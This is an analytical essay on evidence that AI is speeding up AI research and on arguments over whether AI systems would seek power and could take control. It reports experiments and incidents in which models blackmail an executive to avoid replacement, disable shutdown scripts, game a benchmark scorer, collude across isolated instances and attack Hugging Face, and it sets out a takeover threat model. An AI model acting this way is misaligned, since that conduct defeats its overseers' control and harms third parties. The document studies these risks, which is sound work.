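The best direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They wanted to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

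METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and about fifteen interviews with staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

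Three models that Anthropic had not released helped produce this result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company finished training them between July and October. The technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. METR's estimate therefore supersedes the company's. Because the newer models had not been released, outsiders who see only released models may notice an acceleration late or not at all.

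METR's overall judgement, which was less precise than its calculation, put the true speed-up at around 2 on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned news summary, adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is measurement error, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

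Even a real acceleration could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the company was improving at 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, it would have been improving at about 1.2 times that rate without AI.

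This attribution is much weaker than the finding that progress sped up. METR itself thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were an obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability by April 2026 and attributed the acceleration to these models. A new training method can speed up progress for a while whether a person or an AI invents it, and no experiment compared Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI in its work.

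The company's own staff reported far greater effects. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure reported for an earlier model. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the effect on the company could be much smaller. For example, if half the time needed to produce a model is spent on people's work and half on waiting for experiments and training, making the people 12 times faster would make the whole process only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85 times faster.

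Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, although coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line is as useful as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do for the same purpose. He noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

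Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but saw signs that this might change soon. The result is therefore evidence of a feedback loop that still includes humans, and full recursive self-improvement had not begun at Anthropic by October 2026.

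### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say which conclusions depended on the removed evidence, but could not show why it had reached them. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine the evidence.

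ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify keeping almost any evidence of rapid self-improvement secret, and it would become stronger as the evidence did. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

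METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other research. None of this shows the estimate is wrong, but another group with the same access might have relied on different evidence.

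Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. The company's August 2026 risk report said the acceleration was less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. This was METR's second disagreement with the company on the subject. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

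The August statement is now out of date by Anthropic's own account. In a 10 November filing for its share sale, the company said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff would also meet the threshold, but the document for its newest released model, dated 9 November, says that this model does not seem close to doing so. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. He had found no separate announcement of the decision by 12 November, and the filing does not give the forecasts behind it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was right.

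### Benchmarks and research judgement

Benchmarks measure how well a model completes tasks that can be graded, but much of AI research is hard to grade. When researchers disagree about which direction to take for the next six months, or whether a result is too good to be true, it may take a year to find out who was right. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each attempt automatically, so developers have had much more success training models to write code than to choose projects.

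Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the doubling might apply to well-specified tasks but not to messy ones, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new tests of public models, some of which involved messier work, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

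Designing evaluations is research work that METR's staff know well, so the failure is significant. A company whose AI could do everything except this kind of work would still need people to tell it what to do. But these tests covered public models, and Anthropic's best ones were unreleased. The tests also give little indication of how long the weakness will last. Models have improved quickly at other tasks once developers found a way to score them, and a company has a strong incentive to find ways to score research judgement.

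Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in actual use and that the gap is widening. He mainly criticises METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On METR's original test tasks, the time horizon had been doubling about every four months. Naam compared such trends with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. It also fell far behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years.

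Naam is right that evidence from real work should count for more than results on test tasks. But four months is a short period, and people who get better tools often give them harder jobs, which would hold down the measured success rate. He also used little or no Anthropic data, because the company had not released any of comparable detail. His findings and METR's could both be correct, since they concern different companies and different quantities. If so, the models have been improving faster on benchmark tasks than at the messy work of research, much of which still needs people.

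That combination fits premise 1 less well than METR's headline figure does. An intelligence explosion requires AI to get better at research as a whole, and faster progress on tasks that are easy to score contributes only to the extent that those tasks are holding research back.

### How soon AI could do the research alone

In response to the METR report, Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written extensively on intelligence explosions, moved strongly towards the view that AI will soon do all AI research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He moved only moderately towards the view that, once it does, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

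He divides the loop into three steps. First, more capable models must supply more research labour, and he found much stronger evidence for this than he had expected. Second, more labour must produce more total research effort, which it will not do if experiments are the bottleneck. A doubling of speed without such a bottleneck rules out the strictest views he had heard from economists, but he thinks a shortage of computing power could still become important later. Third, more effort must produce better models. Some of the recent speed-up came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which made progress easier, and he takes this as modest evidence that more effort improves models considerably.

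Davidson remains unsure what would happen if the supply of computing power stopped growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but compute was still growing, so the Anthropic data do not show what λ and β would be for a loop running on software alone. Some improvements also work only in larger models, so developers would find fewer of them if they could not scale models up.

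METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. The finding is one reason that some forecast timelines have become very short. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. The same post puts events several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, whereas Naam puts them well behind it. The two use different data, and both extrapolate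 from trends that cover very little time.

The companies are less specific. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor without people but might soon be able to, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposal to slow the process down. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also sell AI, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it gave METR access. Forecasters without that financial interest have guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

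Forecasts that AI will soon do all the research usually extend the recent trend, but the last part of that trend may differ from the rest. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at high speed, the remaining 10 per cent limits the pace, and that is likely to be whatever AI does worst. Once AI can do that part too, the pace could jump. A trend based on the period when AI only assists researchers may therefore overstate progress for a while and then badly understate it.

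One year of benchmark scores from one company is too little to distinguish a one-off gain from a growing feedback loop. If AI assistance doubled the speed of research once, scores would follow a steeper straight line from October 2025 onwards, whereas the line would curve upwards if each better model sped up work on the next. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which would fit a curve. But it also suspects that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration.

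More data will help, but they will arrive after the events they describe. Benchmark scores for a new model show how fast research was going months earlier, when people and AI were developing it. In a sentence added to its share documents on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. People still did much of the work during that acceleration, and the company warns that as Claude takes on more of it, the process may not be easy for any individual or group of humans to understand or control.

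## Whether successors would seek control

A development process that no human fully understands could still produce AI systems that do what people ask. Premise 2, that successors would seek control or that people would hand it to them, therefore needs its own argument. The usual argument is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gain power.

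In this debate, a system has a goal if its actions tend to bring about a certain result in many circumstances and it finds another way to that result when something blocks its first attempt. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and invention. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. An agent could have any amount of intelligence and use it to make paperclips, because knowing how to achieve goals does not determine which goals an agent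 has.

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. This argument works only if reasoning can discover moral truths and knowing them is enough to motivate any rational agent. Human experience counts against the second condition. A con artist may understand a victim's feelings better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to steal. A defender could say that con artists are not fully rational, but would then have to show that a machine that excels at science and strategy must be rational in this more demanding sense.

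The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, so it implies little about which goals are likely. A brilliant surgeon could in principle care only about stamps, but medical schools produce few such surgeons. The thesis rules out the reassuring idea that intelligence guarantees good goals. Working out which goals successors would probably have requires looking at how they come about.

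### Why different goals could call for the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. He warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026).

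The full argument has several steps:

- An advanced AI system will choose its actions by predicting how they affect its goals.
- For most goals, the chance of success rises if the system keeps running, has more resources, becomes more capable and keeps the same goals.
- The system will recognise this and pursue these means, unless something else it values outweighs them.
- A capable enough system will pursue them so far that people lose control.

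Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that supporters of instrumental convergence mostly defend the claim that power is useful and then assume the rest of the argument. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people who pursue some money or influence do not want to rule the world. To conclude that AI would disempower humanity because power is useful, someone has to show that the system would care very little about what it destroyed on the way.

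A supporter can answer that people have these scruples because of their biology and upbringing, and that orthogonality allows a mind without them. This is correct, but the argument then depends on the claim that training does not give AI systems scruples, which convergence alone cannot show.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying every competitor, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is more reassuring about extinction than about control, because strong states have often ruled weaker peoples without exterminating them. An AI system with a modest concern for humans might do the same.

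In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis by using decision theory to work out which choices an agent would tend to favour if its desires were random, an assumption generous to the thesis's supporters. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and keeping more options open later. He does not find a general bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself, and he concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. Thorstad adds, drawing on Gallow's work, that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

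Gallow's result still leaves some reason for worry. People who can switch a system off are a source of uncertainty for it, so an agent that prefers to leave less to chance might prefer to restrain them. But an attempt to restrain them could fail, so trying might leave more to chance. Which consideration is stronger depends on the agent's abilities and desires, which a general theorem about random desires cannot determine.

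Even the bias towards keeping the same goals is disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require it. If an agent stops wanting to make tea and wants coffee instead, it is not failing to take the means to any goal it still has, so changing goals need not involve any error. But an agent that still wants there to be tea tomorrow may foresee that changing its goal today will mean less tea, which seems to be a reason not to change it. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument for convergence relies on the claim that power "promotes" most goals, and he contends that the leading accounts of what promoting a goal means, such as making its achievement more probable, do not support a dangerous form of convergence.

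The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun object to the comparison with ambitious humans. As Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?*, they argue that machines have no reason to develop drives for dominance, because natural selection did not produce them. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings ambition. However, the coffee-fetching robot needs no built-in desire for survival or power to have a reason to avoid being switched off. It only has to recognize that it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off.

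In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this point with Omohundro's own example, the chess computer. He observes that engineers have been making these machines stronger for decades, and that they are no harder to control now that they far outplay every grandmaster. Omohundro's example did fail as a prediction. But a chess program considers only moves on the board, so it cannot take its off switch into account. An agent with access to a company's computers can find out what might stop it and act to prevent that, so the record of chess programs is limited evidence about such agents.

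Convergence also has exceptions that do not depend on scruples. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and an AI that gives way to a more capable one with the same goals. The second case matters for successors that build their own successors, because such a system might readily accept a replacement that shared its goals and resist only one that did not.

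### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it as the value an agent could obtain from a situation by acting as well as possible, averaged over many possible goals.

A small example shows how their result works. An agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick among three others. Give each of the four outcomes a value, drawn independently at random from the same distribution, and ignore ties. Nothing distinguishes the outcomes in advance, so each has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best. Shutting down is the best choice only when the shutdown outcome has the highest value, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. More generally, if staying on gives access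 to n outcomes,

P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1)

In a simple model, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each outcome's value is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, staying on is best 75 per cent of the time. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, it is best 99 per cent of the time. The agent also has more power if it stays on, in the sense that it can reach better outcomes on average. The best of the three outcomes is worth 0.75 on average, while the shutdown outcome is worth 0.5.

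The theorem does not require random values. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the highest number on shutdown, and 18 put it on another outcome. Turner and colleagues proved that such majorities exist in many environments where shutdown is permanent, provided that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid immediate capture, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's normal scoring.

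The theorem proves that the structure of an agent's choices can give it a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, but not that the agent will fight its operators. It covers agents that choose perfectly in simple environments they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Thorstad points out that an agent could increase its power, as Turner and colleagues define it, to benefit humanity or save the whales.

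The count also depends on how someone divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on still offers three outcomes, the same reasoning makes Dreamland the best choice in nine cases out of twelve. A supporter of the reasoning will say that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. Thorstad agrees, but says that counting outcomes is then a poor guide to what a sensible agent does, including when it faces a real off switch.

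The more serious limit is that developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but that does not mean he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options gives him more bad choices without making him more likely to choose one.

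Later work dealt more directly with trained systems. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered all the goals that would have produced good results in training, and argued that an agent that learns one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The same paper notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not generally aim at reward. Reward shapes a network's weights, but the resulting network need not represent reward or pursue it. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's leading systems treat shutdown as something to avoid.

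### How training produces goals nobody chose

The counting argument is strongest where training does not determine which goal a system acquires. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training.

An agent can end up with the wrong goal if its developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a simulated agent whose developers rewarded it for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The developers wanted healthy tomatoes, but the agent could get the same reward by blocking its view, which was easier than watering.

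A developer can also reward the right behaviour and still get a system whose goal fails outside the training environment, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In another of Thorstad's examples, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Collecting keys always helped during training, so the agent learned to pursue keys as well as chests, but its behaviour in training did not show this. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system, which had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, kept cutting as fast as it could where they were scarce and destroyed the forest.

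The agent first pursued keys as a means to an end, then kept pursuing them when they no longer served any purpose. An AI system might come to pursue access to more computers or freedom from interruption in the same way, if these forms of power helped with most of the tasks it trained on. No published case shows this happening on a scale that would threaten human control. But developers could miss it in a capable system, because they cannot determine a network's goals from its weights and a system with unwanted goals might have reason to hide them.

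Thorstad thinks such examples are weak evidence about advanced AI, because the systems in them were very simple. A language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why it is pointless to hoard keys. Russell also gives a darker example, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that language models understand what people mean, so they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction.

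A model that learns from human writing learns about promises, fairness and harm before anyone gives it a task, and developers then train it further to be helpful and honest. It starts with far more of human morality than early theorists expected a machine to have. This is the best reason to expect AI systems to differ from the paperclip maker, a hypothetical AI that follows its instruction literally because it has no other values.

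Asking a model what it would do mainly tests whether it knows the right answer, and it can know the right answer without acting on it. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning to complete tasks, and if the scoring overlooks how they do it, this training can reward conduct that the model would condemn in conversation. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of fraud, blackmail and ambition as well as better conduct. Boudry uses this to explain why models sometimes appear to deceive people. In his view they are continuing a story, and a model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. If he is right, such behaviour is not a sign of hidden ambition. But an agent with real tools can do damage while playing a rogue AI, so developers would still have to prevent it from taking up the role.

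### Competition between AI systems

Even if most developers give their systems good goals, competition might favour the systems without them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's account, in which natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. It does not require DNA or sexual reproduction. Web browsers meet the conditions, since companies copy the features of successful browsers and drop the ones that users abandon.

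AI systems also meet the conditions for natural selection, because companies adapt different agents for different jobs, base new models on old ones, and use more copies of whatever works. Hendrycks argues that the agents that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they increase their own numbers at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and competitors will copy it. Companies that have had no trouble for months will also remove human checks to save time. Butler's machines developed because people kept the ones that served them best, and Hendrycks adds that the agents that serve a firm best may be bad for everybody else.

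Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Farmers also select among animals that vary and inherit their traits, and they have produced docile cows. The result depends on who decides which individuals reproduce. Wild animals survive by their own efforts, whereas developers choose which AI systems to keep, and customers and regulators mostly want obedient ones. AI evolution also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers make large, planned changes instead of waiting for small accidents, and companies borrow ideas across competing lines, which leaves few separate lineages for selection to act on.

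A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents are willing to cheat, and that users copy them 10 per cent more often than honest agents in each round of development. After 50 rounds, the cheats outnumber the honest agents, because 1.1^50 is about 117 and the honest agents began with an advantage of 99 to 1. But if developers detect and discard more than about 9 per cent of the cheats in each round, the cheats become rarer, since 1.1 × 0.91 is about 1. Developers can therefore stop cheats from spreading even if they miss most of them in each round, as long as the detection rate stays above that threshold.

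Detection may not keep up with AI that cheats, because the cheats that survive are the hardest to detect. Boudry quotes a paper in which Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry compare imperfect control of evolving AI to the overuse of antibiotics, which breeds resistant bacteria. They also object that farmers select animals for traits like milk and wool, which do not affect the farmer's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. They add that nobody controls breeding centrally when anyone can download a model and modify it. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and that a criminal who trains an AI to attack computers is still a human selecting for what he wants. The second answer is less reassuring than the first because, although it correctly blames the criminal, his victims would face the same agent whoever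 was to blame.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems which "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, would pose a grave danger. Computer scientists have watched such evolution in sealed digital environments such as Tierra, where small programs competing for memory and processing time evolved into parasites, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping the defenders.

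Recursive self-improvement could create a middle case between domestication and natural selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, has a language model rewrite the code of programming agents, tests the new versions and keeps the useful ones. Boudry regards this as domestication because humans wrote the tests, and he is right about that system. But if the process were fully automated, AI systems would also write the tests and decide which successors to build. Selection would still be intelligent and planned, as Boudry and Friederich require, but humans would no longer do the selecting. Whether the successors suited people would then depend on the goals of the AI systems that selected them.

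### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which sixteen leading models handled email for fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from other developers often did so too. In a variant where the model first considered whether it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it concluded it was being tested. This difference is some evidence against the view that models merely act out an obvious story. But the experimenters designed the scenario to leave the model few good alternatives, so the percentages do not indicate how often models would attempt blackmail in real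 workplaces.

That year, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, also tested whether models would resist being shut down. It had them solve mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to switch off. OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told the models explicitly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared, which suggests that the models had been trying to complete their assignment. Palisade later found that some models still resisted under explicit instructions, so unclear instructions cannot explain every case.

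A much larger incident occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, rather than in an experiment on motives. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

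*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, and were not trying to free themselves or gain a permanent hold on anyone's computers.

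That conclusion rests largely on what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A short investigation on a company's premises also cannot establish why the agents acted as they did. Even so, the agents consistently directed their efforts at the score over several days, which is stronger evidence than any single explanation one of them gave.

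The incident also bears on the hope that models learn human norms from human writing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the investigators' post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that one agent judged the activity malicious during the task and refused to take part. Hundreds of others went ahead. Thorstad is right that such systems can know human norms, but that knowledge did not reliably govern their behaviour.

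The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misconduct by leading companies' agents. Some agents defied what users wanted, while others escaped from a test environment or fabricated their results. The cases involve more than one company, but they don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has counted the far larger number of tasks that agents completed without trouble.

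### Overstepping and seeking power

An agent that breaks rules to finish a task differs from one that seeks power as a lasting aim. Suppose an agent breaks into a database to get a file it needs for a task. If it only wants to finish the task, it will have no use for the database once it has the file, and it will not break in if someone gives it the file. An agent with a lasting aim of power would keep its access after the task ended, seek more access that no task required, and accept a worse result on its task to get that access. It would also do this across unrelated tasks.

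By these tests, the July incident looks like overstepping on a very large scale. Most of the shutdown resistance also looks like overstepping, since a clearer instruction could remove it. The blackmail experiment is harder to classify because the model acted to avoid replacement, but some versions also gave it a business goal that its replacement would abandon. None of this evidence establishes that any current model seeks power for its own sake.

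This does not refute Omohundro and Bostrom, who claimed that machines would seek power as a means rather than for its own sake. The agents gained unauthorised access and recruited one another because this helped with a score, which is roughly the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the agents sought only things specific to the task. They did not try to collect money, computers or influence in general, although the stronger versions of convergence imply that they would.

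The difference between overstepping limits to finish a task and seeking power may shrink as tasks grow longer. An agent that cheats to win a benchmark only has to get around the scorer for a few days. An agent that has to keep a company profitable for ten years can always use more money, better information and fewer interruptions, and it would need to keep them throughout the task. Observers could not easily tell whether it wanted power for its own sake or only to do its task, and its rivals and regulators would face much the same problem in either case.

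## How greater ability could become control

An AI system with a reason to seek money, computers and freedom from interruption would still have to get them from the people who control them now. Premise 3 is that successors would be capable enough to do so. Some writers who accept this premise expect AI systems to defeat humanity in a contest, while others expect people to lose influence without one, because the economy and the state will no longer need them.

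### A lead large enough to dominate the world

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how some experts expect a lead in AI to become dominance. AI would take over AI research, so the leading developer would pull further ahead. Its AI would then design weapons and defences that no rival could match, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles. The leader could then disarm its rivals, or threaten to, with little loss to itself. These experts usually assume that the winner's operators would stay in control of the AI. Others accept much of the same reasoning but doubt that assumption, and conclude that the AI itself would end up with the advantage.

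The value of a lead depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2^6 = 64 times as capable. The ratio stays the same at any steady rate of doubling and rises only while growth is speeding up. The argument that a lead would become control therefore depends on a sustained intelligence explosion, a leader who holds the follower back, or a weapon for which a small lead is enough. The follower might also steal the leader's model, since a trained network is a file that anyone with access can copy.

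### Hundreds of millions of copies

Bostrom imagined a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers" in AI research, hacking, persuasion, making money, planning and weapons design. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

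Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Once a developer had trained the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely, the developer could use the same computers to run copies of it. Karnofsky assumes that this happens around 2036 and takes his estimates of the computing power needed from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. On those figures, the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to use them more efficiently, so their number might soon reach billions.

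Karnofsky argues that software could threaten civilisation without a body, which people often doubt. He compares AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would be alarmed by such an attack, because the attackers could earn money, recruit allies on Earth and operate machines remotely. He accepts that people's ability to switch off the computers would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find some way to protect itself.

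Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, so his essay addresses only whether they could. The figure of several hundred million copies is uncertain because it depends on how much computing power each copy needs, and nobody knows how much it would take to run a network that could do everything a good scientist does. Copies of one system would also tend to share its mistakes, so a method that caught one copy might catch the rest. Different people would not have that weakness, although they would find it harder to agree on a plan.

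### From intelligence to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools, which now include AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable without limit, but they deny that people must therefore let it become powerful.

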